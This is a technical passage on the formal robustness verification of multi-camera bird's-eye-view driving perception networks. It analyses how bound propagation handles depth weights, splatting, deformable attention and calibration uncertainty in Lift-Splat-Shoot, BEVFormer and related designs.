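The network takes six images of 128 × 352 pixels and two calibration matrices for each camera. The intrinsic matrix describes the lens and sensor, and the extrinsic matrix gives the camera's position and direction on the vehicle.

A convolutional backbone, EfficientNet-B0, turns each image into a coarse grid with one position for every 16 × 16 pixels, or 1,056 positions across all six cameras. For each position it outputs a feature vector c, which describes what is visible there, and one score for each of the 41 depth steps of 1 m between 4 m and 45 m. Softmax turns the scores into weights α₁ to α₄₁ that add up to 1.

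The "lift" step places a copy of the feature vector at every depth along the ray through that position and scales it by the weight:

c_d = α_d · c.

The network can place a feature at a single point by putting all the weight on one depth, or spread it along the whole ray when the depth is ambiguous.

Next, the calibration matrices convert each combination of image position and depth into a point in metres around the vehicle. This calculation has no learned parameters. The "splat" step ignores each point's height, assigns the point to the nearest cell in a 200 × 200 grid of half-metre cells, and adds up the feature vectors in each cell. A second convolutional network, built from ResNet blocks, then processes the grid and labels its cells.

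"Shoot" refers to an optional planning step, which adds up predicted costs along each of 1,000 template trajectories and picks the one with the lowest total. The network has 14.3 million parameters and ran at 35 frames per second on a Titan V graphics card.

### Later networks that keep the scheme

*BEVDet* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reused the view transformation to detect objects as three-dimensional boxes. *BEVDepth* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2022) still multiplied features by depth weights but trained the depth scores against lidar measurements. Newer networks include BEVNeXt, which makes the depth predictions more consistent (listed in *DenseBEV*, 2025), and GeoBEV, which samples the scene differently (listed in *MIC-BEV*, 2025).

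The table gives the size of the view transformation for six cameras. Each product is one depth weight times one feature entry. The first row assumes 64 feature entries, as in BEVDet. The BEVDepth row uses the settings that *MatrixVT* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2022) gives for its experiments based on BEVDepth.

| Network | Image size | Image positions | Depths | Feature entries | BEV grid | Products per frame |
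|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 128 × 352 | 1,056 | 41 | 64 | 200 × 200 | 2.8 million |
| BEVDet-Tiny | 256 × 704 | 4,224 | 59 | 64 | 128 × 128 | 16 million |
| BEVDepth | 256 × 704 | 4,224 | 112 | 80 | 128 × 128 | 38 million |
| BEVDet-Base | 640 × 1600 | 24,000 | 118 | 64 | 256 × 256 | 181 million |

By comparison, one attention layer with 196 tokens and twelve heads of 64 entries computes about 29 million query-key products. The original view transformation is therefore smaller than one layer of a standard vision transformer, and it runs only once per frame.

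Some networks in this family still use attention in the image backbone. BEVDet-Tiny and BEVDet-Base use Swin, a vision transformer. *Revisiting Birds Eye View Perception Models with Frozen Foundation Models* (2025) replaces EfficientNet's features with those of DINOv2, another vision transformer. In these networks, softmax, layer normalization and query-key products complicate verification even before the view transformation.

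### What each operation does to the bounds

The analysis from here on is an original derivation from the published equations. It initially assumes that the calibration is known exactly and only the pixels vary.

| Step | Operations | Effect on the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Image backbone | convolutions, smooth activations, channel factors that depend on the image | loose at every activation and every factor |
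| Depth weights | softmax over 41 scores | loose |
| Lift | depth weight × feature entry | loose |
| Projection | calibration matrices × fixed positions | none, because the results are constants |
| Splat | sums over fixed groups of points | none, because the map is linear |
| BEV network | convolutions, batch normalization, ReLU | loose at unstable ReLUs |

With fixed calibration, every point always lands in the same cell. Zhou, Ge and colleagues write the splat as multiplication by a fixed matrix of zeros and ones. Bound propagation handles this multiplication exactly. In a backward pass, the verifier just copies each cell's coefficient to the points that fall into that cell.

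Philion and Fidler sum the features in each cell instead of taking the maximum, to save memory. This also means a verifier has one less nonlinear operation to relax. They compute the sums by sorting all points by cell, forming a running total, and subtracting the totals at the cell boundaries. Interval arithmetic would give loose bounds on this subtraction, as it does for x − x, because the two totals share most of their terms. Linear bounds cancel the shared terms, and a verifier can avoid the subtraction entirely by using the matrix.

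Published verifiers cover all these types of operation. GenBaB bounds softmax and products of variables in small vision transformers, and verifiers routinely handle convolutions, batch normalization and ReLU. The matrix for the original network would have 1.7 billion entries, at most about 43,000 of them nonzero, so a tool would need to store it in sparse form or use an equivalent indexing operation. The bounds might still not be useful. The network has 811,008 input values, compared with 3,072 in the competition's transformers, and nobody appears to have published a verifier's results for it.

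### One image position and two depths

In a small example that isolates the new difficulty, one image position has two possible depths, whose scores s₁ and s₂ each lie in [−0.5, 0.5]. Its feature f has a single entry in [0.9, 1.1]. The two depths fall into different cells, which receive α₁f and α₂f.

Each weight lies between 0.269 and 0.731, so each cell lies between 0.242 and 0.804. A verifier that bounds the cells separately and adds the results gets a range of 0.484 to 1.608 for their sum. But the weights add up to 1, so the sum equals f, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the verifier's range is more than five times too wide. It includes cases the network cannot produce, in which an object appears at both distances at nearly three quarters of its full strength or fades at both.

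This matters because the convolutions after the splat combine neighbouring cells. Verifying a convolution that adds the two cells requires a tight bound on their sum. A convolution that detects edges may subtract them, and the largest possible difference is 0.462 × 1.1 = 0.508. The table compares several ways of bounding the sum and the difference.

| Method | Largest sum | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
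| Separate interval for each cell | 1.608 | 0.562 |
| Exact softmax, worst feature value for each cell | 1.100 | 0.562 |
| Product planes, straight lines for the weights | 1.116 | 0.522 |
| Zonotope that keeps α₂ = 1 − α₁ | 1.146 | 0.508 |
| Product planes that keep α₁ + α₂ = 1 | 1.100 | 0.508 |
| True maximum | 1.100 | 0.508 |

The second row applies the corner method of Rezazadeh and Davoodi. It handles the weights exactly, but first fixes the feature at its worst value for each cell. For the difference, it uses 1.1 in one cell and 0.9 in the other, although both cells receive the same feature. The zonotope does track the shared feature, but it bounds the remainder of each product with a separate noise variable, so the two remainders can't cancel in the sum. A polynomial zonotope would give the right values in both columns, because it represents these products exactly.

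The fifth row needs only a small change to ordinary bound propagation. Working backwards from the sum of the cells, the verifier replaces both products with the first upper plane of 2020 and obtains

1.1(α₁ + α₂) + 0.538f − 0.592.

If the verifier then sets both weights to their maximum of 0.731, the bound is 1.608. But α₁ + α₂ is always 1, so it can first add μ(1 − α₁ − α₂), which equals zero, for any number μ. With μ = 1.1, the weights cancel and the expression becomes 0.538f + 0.508, which is at most 1.1.

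Every value of μ gives a sound bound, so the verifier can tune μ by gradient steps, as it already does for the slopes of its ReLU bounds. It needs one μ per image position, or 1,056 for each bound on an output of the original network. The bound also depends on the choice of plane. With the second upper plane for both products, the bound on the sum is 1.192 even when the weights add up to 1.

*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses similar multipliers to make bound propagation account for constraints in general optimization problems, but it applies them to constraints that the solver has already rewritten as linear functions of the inputs. That would not help here, because every image satisfies α₁ + α₂ = 1, so the rewritten constraint excludes no inputs. The multiplier has to act on the weights themselves, before the verifier replaces them with bounds in terms of the scores.

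### All 41 depths

Separate bounds on the cells become looser with more depths. Suppose all 41 scores lie in [−0.5, 0.5] and the feature is again in [0.9, 1.1]. Each weight then lies between 0.009 and 0.064. Summing the separate cell bounds gives a range of 0.336 to 2.870 for the total, but the true range is still 0.9 to 1.1. Adding more depths changes little because, for scores in this range, the upper limits on the weights never add up to more than e (about 2.72).

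The loss is much smaller when the network strongly favors one depth. If one depth's score is 8 higher than all the others and every score may still move by 0.5, the separate bounds on the sum are 0.873 and 1.134. Networks that learn to concentrate their prediction on one depth should therefore be easier to bound at this step.

The original training method does little to make the predicted depth sharp, because the only feedback comes from errors in the final map. Li and colleagues measured the depth error of a detector of this type. For pixels on objects, the error averaged 3.03 times the true distance, and lidar supervision reduced it to 0.23 times. Lidar supervision may therefore help verification as well as accuracy, although nobody has tested this.

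BEVDepth also adds convolutions between the lift and the splat to correct features that the network has placed at the wrong depth. After these convolutions, the cells no longer add up to the feature. The multiplier μ still works because it acts on the depth weights, which come before the convolutions.

Neither the constraint nor the multiplier accounts for the dependence between the depth scores and the features, which are computed from the same pixels. A bound that uses only their intervals loses this dependence, as it does for attention scores and values.

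### Leaving out the predicted depth

If the depth weights were constants, the lift would be linear too, and the whole view transformation would add no looseness. Philion and Fidler compared their network with the Orthographic Feature Transform (OFT), which in effect gives every depth the same weight, so their results give an idea of how much accuracy constant weights would lose. The scores are intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover.

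| Task | OFT, no predicted depth | Lift-Splat-Shoot |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, nuScenes | 30.05 | 32.07 |
| Vehicles, Lyft | 40.43 | 44.64 |
| Drivable area, nuScenes | 71.69 | 72.94 |
| Lane boundaries, nuScenes | 18.07 | 19.96 |

Li and colleagues replaced the predicted weights with random ones, which they kept frozen in training and testing. Mean average precision, a standard score for object detection, fell only from 28.2% to 24.5% when the random weights were spread over the depths. It fell to 17.6% when all the weight at each position was on one random depth. Replacing the predicted weights with true depths from lidar raised the score from 28.2% to 47.0%.

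So the original scheme's depth prediction contributes little to accuracy, and a designer who wanted a certificate could give it up with a modest loss. The loss grows as depth prediction improves. With lidar supervision and other changes to the depth module, BEVDepth reached 32.2% on single frames, almost eight points above the frozen random weights.

Some more recent networks work without predicted depth. *CAM3DNet* (2026) describes M²BEV and FastBEV as assuming uniform depth along each ray while remaining competitive. The sampling method that Yokokawa and Kasahara speed up doesn't use predicted depth either. It projects each map cell into the cameras at eight heights, interpolates the image features at those points, averages over the cameras that see each point, and sums over the heights. With fixed calibration, the positions, interpolation weights and set of cameras are constant, so every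 map feature is a fixed weighted sum of image features. Their version of this pipeline scored 46.9 in intersection over union on nuScenes, but it used larger images (448 × 800 pixels), so the score is not directly comparable with those in the table.

### When the calibration is uncertain

A real vehicle's calibration is never exact, and it differs from one car to the next. The splat matrix depends on it, so a certificate for one calibration doesn't apply to another car of the same model, or to the same car after recalibration.

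If a camera is knocked out of position and its calibration numbers aren't updated, the images change but every point still lands in its usual grid cell, so the network's output changes continuously with the image. A verifier then needs a description of all the images the moved camera could record. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) addresses this problem. If the image is fixed and the calibration numbers vary instead, the points move across the grid.

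In this second situation the output is discontinuous. Suppose a point carries a feature of 0.5 and lies 1 mm from the boundary between two cells. A shift of 2 mm moves the whole 0.5 from one cell to the other. At the crossing, any linear upper bound on the first cell must be at least 0.5 and any linear lower bound at most 0. The gap between the bounds is therefore at least 0.5 there, however small the permitted shift is, provided it can carry the point across the boundary. For pixel changes, the bounds tighten as the radius shrinks.

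Rotating a camera moves distant points more than near ones. A rotation of 1° moves a point 45 m away by 0.79 m, more than the width of a cell, and a point 4 m away by 0.07 m.

The jumps also make an exact answer possible in simple cases. In the original network, the features and depth weights don't depend on the extrinsic matrix, so they are constant for a fixed image. The output can change only when a point crosses a boundary, so a verifier can list the crossings and run the network once for each resulting arrangement of points.

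If a single camera's assumed position may be off by up to 1 mm along each of the two grid axes, and its 7,216 points are spread evenly over the cells, about 29 points can cross a boundary along each axis. That makes up to about 900 arrangements, which take 26 seconds to check at 35 frames per second. For an error of 1 cm, there are about 84,000 arrangements and the check takes 40 minutes. If all six cameras can shift independently by 1 mm, there are 900⁶, or about 5 × 10¹⁷, arrangements, which is too many to enumerate. Rotations add three more numbers per camera and move each point by a different amount.

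In BEVDepth, calibration has a second effect, because the network that predicts the depth scores takes both calibration matrices as inputs and uses them to compute factors that multiply the image features. These factors are constant when the calibration is fixed, but when it is uncertain they vary, and so do the depth weights. The output then also changes between crossings, so a verifier has to bound it within every arrangement.

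Replacing the nearest-cell rule with a smooth one would remove the jumps, so a small shift would change the map only slightly. Zhou, Ge and colleagues note that their matrix can also represent other rules, such as Gaussian sampling, in which each point contributes to several cells with weights that depend on distance. These weights would vary with the calibration, however, so a verifier would have to bound another product of uncertain quantities. The network would probably also need retraining.

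Tests with random calibration errors show that these networks are sensitive to them, at least when the errors are large. Philion and Fidler found that a model trained with noisy extrinsic matrices performed better under strong noise, while a model trained without noise performed best when the errors were small. *MapLightning* (2026) reports on a map-building network that projects image features into a dense BEV grid. Under the largest errors tested, its mean average precision on nuScenes fell from 26.7 to 12.8 for rotation errors and to 7.5 for translation errors.

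The MapLightning network does not use the extrinsic matrices, so it stayed at 35.3 throughout. No verifier is needed to prove that changing the matrices cannot affect its output. The test left the images unchanged, so it does not show how the network would perform if a camera physically moved.

*BEVHeight++* (2023) tilted the cameras by random amounts, transformed the images to match, and kept the calibration correct. BEVDepth's accuracy on vehicles still fell from 60.75% to 9.48%. If certification fails for tilts of that size, the cause is more likely to be a fragile network than a loose bound.

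## BEVFormer: collecting camera features by attention

*BEVFormer* works in the opposite direction from Lift-Splat-Shoot, with each map cell gathering features from the places in the images where its patch of ground should appear. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) chose this direction because errors in predicted depth carry over into a depth-based map. Their network needs no depth estimate, but the places it reads from can shift when the image changes, so a verifier has to account for every place they could shift to.

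### One frame, step by step

A convolutional backbone, ResNet-101, turns six camera images of 900 × 1600 pixels into feature maps that are 16, 32 and 64 times smaller on each side. Each position in these maps holds a vector of 256 entries, and the finest maps have about 34,000 positions across the six cameras.

The BEV grid has 200 × 200 cells, each 0.512 m wide. Each cell has a query, a vector of 256 numbers that stays fixed after training and so starts out the same for every scene. These starting queries account for about 10 million of the network's 69 million parameters. They pass through six encoder layers, which each perform three steps:

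1. Temporal self-attention updates every cell from the map of the previous frame, after shifting that map to compensate for the vehicle's own movement.
2. Spatial cross-attention updates every cell from the current camera features.
3. A feed-forward block processes each cell separately.

In the spatial step, the network places four reference points on a vertical line through the cell, at heights between −5 m and 3 m. It uses the calibration matrices to project these points into the camera images. A cell usually appears in only one or two of them. The network reads features at a few places around each projected point, adds up the results over the four heights, and averages them over the cameras in which the cell appears.

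A detection head then turns the finished map into boxes. It uses 900 learned object queries, each of which predicts one box as ten numbers that encode its size, centre, heading and velocity. The head keeps the 300 boxes with the highest confidence. For map segmentation, a different head uses one learned query per class.

On a V100 graphics card, the backbone takes 391 ms per frame, the encoder 130 ms and the head 19 ms. The best version reached a nuScenes detection score (NDS) of 56.9% on the test set. Half of NDS comes from mean average precision and half from errors in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes.

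### Reading a few places instead of all of them

Both attention steps use deformable attention, which Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, introduced for detecting objects in single images. For one attention head and one reference point p, the output is

A₁·v(p + Δ₁) + A₂·v(p + Δ₂) + A₃·v(p + Δ₃) + A₄·v(p + Δ₄),

where v(·) is the value vector at a place in the feature map. A linear map of the query produces the four offsets Δ, which can have any size. Another linear map of the query produces four scores, and softmax turns them into the weights A. An offset rarely lands exactly on a position of the feature map, so the network interpolates between the four nearest positions.

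This design has no keys and computes each score from the query alone, so it avoids the product of two varying vectors that Ataei's hardness proof relies on. The verifier has to bound a lookup of camera features instead.

With the eight heads that Zhu and colleagues use by default, a cell reads 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 places in each camera that sees its whole pillar. With one camera per cell and one feature scale, this gives 5.1 million lookups per layer. Each lookup returns 32 entries, and multiplying them by the attention weights takes 164 million products per layer, compared with 2.8 million for the whole view transformation of the original Lift-Splat-Shoot.

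### The first layer is linear

Nobody appears to have published bounds for BEVFormer. The derivation below is original, and was checked against the equations of Zhu and colleagues and of Li and colleagues. It assumes at first that the calibration is exact and only the pixels vary.

On the first frame of a drive there is no previous map, so the network uses two copies of the current queries in its place. In the first layer these are the learned starting queries, which don't depend on the image, so the temporal step computes a constant. The spatial step uses this constant as its query, so its offsets and attention weights are also constant. It therefore reads image features from fixed locations and combines them in a fixed weighted sum, which bound propagation handles exactly.

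The verifier first loses precision in the encoder at the layer normalization after this sum, where it has to bound a division for each cell. From the second layer on, both the queries and the reading positions depend on the images.

| Step on the first frame | Layer 1 | Layers 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal self-attention | constant | varying weights, varying places, varying map |
| Spatial cross-attention | linear in the image features | varying weights, varying places, varying features |
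| Layer normalization | constant before the spatial step, loose after it | loose |
| Feed-forward block | loose at its activations | loose at its activations |

The detection head repeats the pattern. Its first layer starts from learned object queries, so it reads the map at fixed places. The places that later layers read depend on the input, and each of these layers also applies ordinary attention among the 900 queries, with 810,000 scores per attention head. Zhu and colleagues describe a refinement in which each layer moves the reference point to the centre of the box that the previous layer predicted and scales the offsets by the size of that box. With this refinement, the reading position includes a product of two uncertain quantities, the offset and the box size.

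### A lookup at an uncertain place

Suppose one row of a feature map holds the values 0, 10 and 0, and the network reads it at the centre. With an offset p of at most one position, interpolation returns 10(1 − |p|). The result lies in [9, 10] if the offset can be up to 0.1 in either direction, and in [0, 10] if it can be up to 1. The second interval is too wide to establish whether the network read the feature at all. The last column of the table also allows each of the three values to vary by 0.5.

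| Largest offset | Result, features known | Result, features uncertain by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 to 10 | 8.5 to 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 to 10 | 4.5 to 10.5 |
| 1 | 0 to 10 | −0.5 to 10.5 |

An offset of one position corresponds to 16 pixels on the finest feature map and 64 on the coarsest. Modest uncertainty in the query can produce an offset of this size. If each of the 256 query entries may vary by 0.1 and the weights that produce the offset all have size 0.02, interval arithmetic allows the offset to vary by 0.51 positions. Linear bounds may be tighter.

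The ranges are easy to compute. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, solved a closely related problem, in which a deformation moves the pixels of a known image by a limited distance. They interpolate at the moved positions and find the extreme values by checking a few candidate points. If the possible positions form a rectangle, the candidates are its corners, the points where its edges cross the lines of the pixel grid, and the grid points inside it. Moving a pixel by up to one position both horizontally and vertically gives nine candidates, and moving it by up to two gives 25.

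This also works when the features are uncertain, because interpolation weights are never negative. The smallest possible result at any position comes from interpolating the features' lower bounds, so the verifier can interpolate those bounds at every candidate and take the minimum. This minimum is exact if features and position vary independently.

Linear bounds are harder to obtain. In the row 0, 10, 0, the result peaks at offset 0, much as ReLU has a kink at zero. If the offset ranges over [−r, r], any linear upper bound must be at least 10 at the centre. Any linear lower bound must be at most 10(1 − r) there, because it can't exceed the true result at either end. The gap is therefore at least 10r. Halving the offset range only halves this gap, whereas halving both ranges in a product of two varying quantities cuts its gap to a quarter. If the features are known, splitting the range at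 the peak removes the gap in one dimension.

In two dimensions, splitting at the grid lines still leaves products. Within one square of the grid, each feature contributes

(attention weight) × (horizontal fraction) × (vertical fraction) × (feature),

and from the second layer on, all four factors vary with the image. Existing rules for products can enclose this expression two factors at a time, with an extra error at each step.

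Linear bounds are still worth using because they can be tighter than interval bounds. Suppose a row holds 0, 10 and 20, and a head averages two reads at offsets e and −e from the middle value, with e anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval bounds give a range of 5 to 15 for the average. Both reads are linear in e here, so linear bounds give the true average, 10.

Keeping the link between positions and features would also help. For example, a change in the image might move an object from one feature position to the next, so that the two values shift together from (10, 0) to (0, 10) and the reading position moves with the object. Halfway through, both values are 5 and the network reads 5, the lowest result it can produce. A verifier that bounds the features and the position separately also includes cases where the network reads a position the object has left, so its lower bound is 0.

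Some of this uncertainty would remain even with tight bounds. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023) shows that patches placed in an image can redirect where Deformable DETR reads and ruin its detections.

### The previous frame

BEVFormer stores its finished map and feeds it into the next frame. The effect on the bounds depends on the property being verified. If the property allows changes to the current images only, the stored map is a constant, and the spatial step of the first layer stays linear on every frame. The certificate then does not cover noise that was already present half a second earlier.

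If the earlier images may vary too, the stored map is uncertain, and the difficulty begins in the first layer. The network predicts the temporal offsets from the current queries and the previous map, so the previous map affects both where the network reads and the values it reads there. The result feeds into the query for the spatial step, so the sampling positions in the camera images also vary.

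The uncertainty then goes around the loop again. As a simple model, let w be the width of the bounds on the stored map, and suppose that each frame multiplies this width by a factor a and adds b for the new images:

next w = a·w + b.

With a = 0.8, the width never exceeds 5b. With a = 1.2, it passes 7,000b after 40 frames, the number of annotated frames in a 20-second nuScenes scene. The effect of old disturbances may well fade in the network itself, which corresponds to a factor below 1, but the factor in the proof also includes the looseness of the bounds. Unrolling a whole scene to verify it requires passing bounds through 240 encoder layers.

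The ablation tests by Li and colleagues suggest how much accuracy BEVFormer would lose if these steps were simplified. They did not measure the effects on the bounds, which follow from the equations.

| Change to the network | NDS before | NDS after | Effect on the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict temporal offsets and weights from the current queries only | 51.7% | 51.3% | the first layer reads the previous map at fixed places |
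| Use one encoder layer instead of six | 51.7% | 50.1% | with a known previous map, all spatial attention is linear in the image features |
| Drop the previous map | 51.7% | 44.8% | no feedback between frames |
| Also drop the predicted offsets and weights in the spatial step | 44.8% | 42.3% | spatial attention is linear in the image features in every layer |

The single-layer network seems to offer the best trade-off. It loses 1.6 points, and its encoder takes 25 ms instead of 130 ms. When verifying a property of the current frame alone, its encoder contains no moving lookups, though the backbone and the detection head would still have to be bounded. Dropping the previous map reduces accuracy the most because a single frame contains little information about speed, and the average velocity error roughly doubles from 0.39 to 0.80 m/s.

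The version in the last row still applies self-attention between map cells, presumably with moving positions. Even so, it scores higher than Lift-Splat-Shoot, which reached 39.7% with the same detection head.

### Moving lookups in the backbone

The first encoder layer is linear in the image features, but the backbone may already have computed those features using lookups whose positions depend on the image. The ResNet-101 that Li and colleagues use contains deformable convolutions. An ordinary 3 × 3 convolution reads nine neighbouring positions and sums the values with fixed weights. *Deformable Convolutional Networks* (2017) describes a version that first runs another convolution over the same feature map to predict an offset for each of the nine positions, then reads at the shifted positions.

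A deformable convolution computes its sampling positions from the same feature map that it samples. The positions and the sampled values therefore both depend on the pixels from the start, whereas the sampling positions in the encoder's first layer are constant. On the finest feature maps, one such convolution performs about 300,000 lookups across the six cameras, before the encoder starts.

Later versions of deformable convolution add further products. According to *Region-Aware Deformable Convolutions* (2025), the second version multiplies each value it reads by a factor that the network predicts, and the third uses softmax to make these factors add up to 1. The third version is close to deformable attention. Li and colleagues also tested the VoVNet-99 backbone, and their description of it mentions no deformable convolution. It scored higher than ResNet-101 on the test set, but it had the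 advantage of extra depth data in training.

Chip designers have simplified deformable convolution for reasons unrelated to proofs. *Algorithm-hardware Co-design for Deformable Convolution* (2020) proposes limiting the offsets to a fixed range and rounding them to whole positions. The limit would give a verifier a bound on every reading position that holds for all inputs. Rounding removes the uncertainty about a position when all possible offsets round to the same value, but otherwise it can make the output jump. For a read centred on the 10 in the row 0, 10, 0, every offset below 0.5 rounds to zero, so the result is exactly 10. At an offset of 0.5 the result drops to 0, and no linear bounds can follow that jump closely.

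### When the calibration is uncertain

When the images are fixed and the calibration numbers vary, points in Lift-Splat-Shoot jump between map cells. In BEVFormer, the reference points move across the images, and the features sampled there change continuously because they are interpolated. In the first layer, the feature map is known and only the sampling positions vary. Ruoss and colleagues solved this problem for images.

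The six images together cover a full circle with 9,600 pixel columns, so turning a camera by 1° slides a point by roughly 25 columns, or one and a half positions on the finest feature map. Over that distance, the value read from the row 0, 10, 0 can be anything from 0 to 10.

However, all the points in one camera move together, and a verifier can use this. Ruoss and colleagues limited how much the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ. In their small worked example, the bound on the margin was −0.125 without this constraint and 0.0625 with it, so the proof needed the constraint to succeed.

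Some jumps remain because the network averages over only the cameras that see a cell. A camera drops out of the average when the last of the cell's reference points leaves its image. If two cameras contribute 1 and 8, the average is 4.5, and it jumps to 8 when the first camera drops out.

Li and colleagues added random noise to the camera calibration, with a standard deviation of 2° on each rotation axis and about 4.5 cm on each translation axis. NDS fell by 14.3% for the full network and by 8.9% for a version trained with noisy calibration. The version without predicted offsets, which is easier to bound, lost 17.3%, compared with 15.2% for the same network with offsets. The offsets probably let the network use features near a reference point that is slightly wrong. A version in which each cell attends to all the features of the cameras that see it lost only 4.0%.

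### Networks whose queries read every token

Other multi-camera networks use ordinary attention, in which every query attends to every image position. This avoids moving lookups, but each query must attend to thousands of keys. *Cross-view Transformers for real-time Map-view Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2022) uses a coarse map of 25 × 25 cells, which attends first to a small set of feature maps and then to a finer set. *PETR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) has no map, and its 1,500 object queries attend directly to the image features and predict boxes.

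The table gives the number of keys for six cameras and one attention head. The last row covers the hypothetical case in which every BEVFormer cell attends to every position.

| Network | Queries | Keys per query | Scores per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vision transformer | 196 | 196 | 38,416 |
| Cross-View Transformer, first block | 625 | 2,520 | 1.6 million |
| Cross-View Transformer, second block | 625 | 10,080 | 6.3 million |
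| PETR, 384 × 1056 images | 1,500 | 9,504 | 14 million |
| PETR, 512 × 1408 images | 1,500 | 16,896 | 25 million |
| PETR, 900 × 1600 images | 1,500 | about 34,000 | about 50 million |
| BEVFormer's grid with full attention | 40,000 | about 34,000 | about 1.4 billion |

Li and colleagues consider that last computation too demanding to run. To test full attention, they shrank the map to 100 × 100 cells, used one feature scale, and limited each cell to features from the cameras that cover it. Training still needed about 36 GB of graphics memory, compared with 20 GB for deformable attention, and NDS was 40.4% compared with 44.8%.

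In both the Cross-View Transformer and PETR, the first layer's queries are learned and don't depend on the image. PETR applies self-attention among its queries before they attend to the images, as the pseudo-code in *FQ-PETR* (2025) confirms, but the output is still constant because the inputs are. The first cross-attention to the images is therefore the fixed-query case, which Ataei proved tractable for one query and tokens that vary independently. Neighbouring image features depend on many of the same pixels, so treating them as independent would give a valid bound for the network, but not an exact one. From the second layer on, the queries depend on the images, so every score is again a product of two varying vectors.

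These networks respond smoothly to changes in calibration. PETR computes the possible 3D positions along each pixel's ray, passes them through a small network, and adds the result to the image feature to form a key. If the calibration is exact, the added vector is constant, and Liu and colleagues point out that a system can compute the positions in advance. If the calibration is uncertain, the vector changes continuously, so no point jumps from one cell or camera to another. PETR depends heavily on this vector. Its mean average precision was 30.5% with the 3D positions and 6.9% with only ordinary image positions.

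Thousands of keys do not by themselves loosen the softmax bound. Suppose half the keys have value 1, the other half have value −1, and every score may vary by up to 0.5 above or below the same number. The output can then range from −0.46 to 0.46, whether there are four keys or 10,080. More keys mainly add computation, because the exact method of Rezazadeh and Davoodi has to sort all the keys for every query, head and output bound.

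The published formula of the Cross-View Transformer limits the scores in another way. Each score is the cosine of the angle between a query and a key, so it lies between −1 and 1 for every possible image. If the program followed this formula exactly, each of 10,080 weights would stay below 0.08%, and no cell could concentrate on one place. Zhou and Krähenbühl's program therefore probably scales the cosine before computing the weights, which would widen the range by the same factor. Dividing by the length of the key also causes the same difficulty as the division in layer normalization.

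Two of Zhou and Krähenbühl's ablation tests suggest a network that would be easier to verify. The full model scored 36.0 in intersection over union for vehicles. Leaving the image features out of the keys lowered the score to 33.2. The keys then contain only the directions of the camera rays, so with fixed calibration the first block's attention weights are constants and the block is linear in the image features. Keeping the map queries fixed between the two blocks gave 33.6. Doing both would make every attention weight constant, but they did not test the combination. Each simplified version still scored higher than Lift-Splat-Shoot, which scored 32.1.

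### What newer designs have changed

Some work since 2025 speeds up BEVFormer without changing what it computes. Yokokawa and Kasahara merged the steps of sampling-based view transformations into a single program and applied the same idea to BEVFormer's spatial cross-attention. The merged version matches the original operation exactly, so it is just as hard to bound.

State-space models are a more substantial replacement. They process tokens as a sequence and keep a running summary, so computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. *MamBEV* (2025) uses one instead of cross-attention to carry image features into the map, but keeps a deformable attention layer among the map cells. *Deformba* (2026) combines a state-space model with learned sampling offsets and still uses a ResNet-101 with deformable convolutions in some tests. Both therefore still look up features at locations that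 change with the input. The attention module they compete with is small. *Deformba* lists 156,000 parameters for a deformable cross-attention module, though that is about twice as many as an entire vision transformer has in the verification competition.

Designs for car hardware have gone further towards fixed positions. *Fast-BEV++* (2025) rebuilds the view transformation from three standard operations, which look up an index, gather the features and rearrange them. With fixed calibration the indices should be constants, so this part would be linear. Fast-BEV++ can also include learned depth estimates, which would presumably bring back the product of a depth weight and a feature that makes the bounds for Lift-Splat-Shoot loose.

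Many planning networks, which predict the vehicle's path directly from the images, now avoid a dense map or compress it. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists BEV features as one input among several, alongside object queries, vectors for lanes and vehicles, and the tokens of vision-language models. Some compressed designs still compute the full map first. According to *BEVCast* (2026), the planner SSR reduces dense BEV features to 16 tokens, and VAD plans with vectors but keeps a BEV encoder. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports better driving when the planner receives the map in patches of up to 4 × 4 cells. That would cut a 200 × 200 map from 40,000 tokens to 2,500, but only after the view transformation has computed the full map.

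Que, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving*, found that the map accounted for 60% of the parameters in a strong recent planner and left it out of their own network. This network collects camera features with 32 learned queries. Half sample features at projected 3D points, and the other half attend to features labelled with their viewing rays. The network therefore still uses both deformable and global attention, but has 16 sampling queries, compared with BEVFormer's 40,000.

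*GGDriver* (2026) projects each candidate path into the camera images and selects the patches along it with a fixed geometric rule, so it needs no map or learned offsets. If the candidate path depends on the image, a small change in the image can add or remove a patch, so patch selection may introduce jumps like those in Lift-Splat-Shoot.

*NTR* (2026) also describes a planner that compresses the images into a few tokens without predicting objects or a map. Its developers report that they have integrated it into the planning software of a real vehicle, but they do not say that customers can buy such a vehicle. *PRIX* (2025) goes furthest in removing geometry. Its learned query attends to the camera tokens without any calibration data, so calibration errors can't affect the network. This works because training on one fixed arrangement of cameras builds the geometry into the weights. A car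 with its cameras in different places would probably need a retrained network and a new certificate.

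## The closest verified results to a multi-camera driving network

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a formal verification of a BEV network or any other network that combines images from several cameras. None of the 30 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition is named as a BEV or multi-camera network, but this is weak evidence because the competition includes only benchmarks that somebody proposes. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues verified only the last layers of an actual driving network.

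The closest verified results that start from camera pixels use one camera and small images. Most come from the competition, and one from a 2026 verifier for camera motion.

### Small detectors and traffic signs

The table shows the 2025 results of α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, on the competition's vision benchmarks closest to driving or to the input size of a driving network. The third column gives the number of input values that may change.

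| Benchmark | Task | Values that may change | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | detect objects | 8,112 | 72 | 61 | 0 |
| CCTSDB | detect traffic signs | 2 | 39 | 11 | 28 |
| Traffic Signs Recognition | classify a traffic sign | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 43 |
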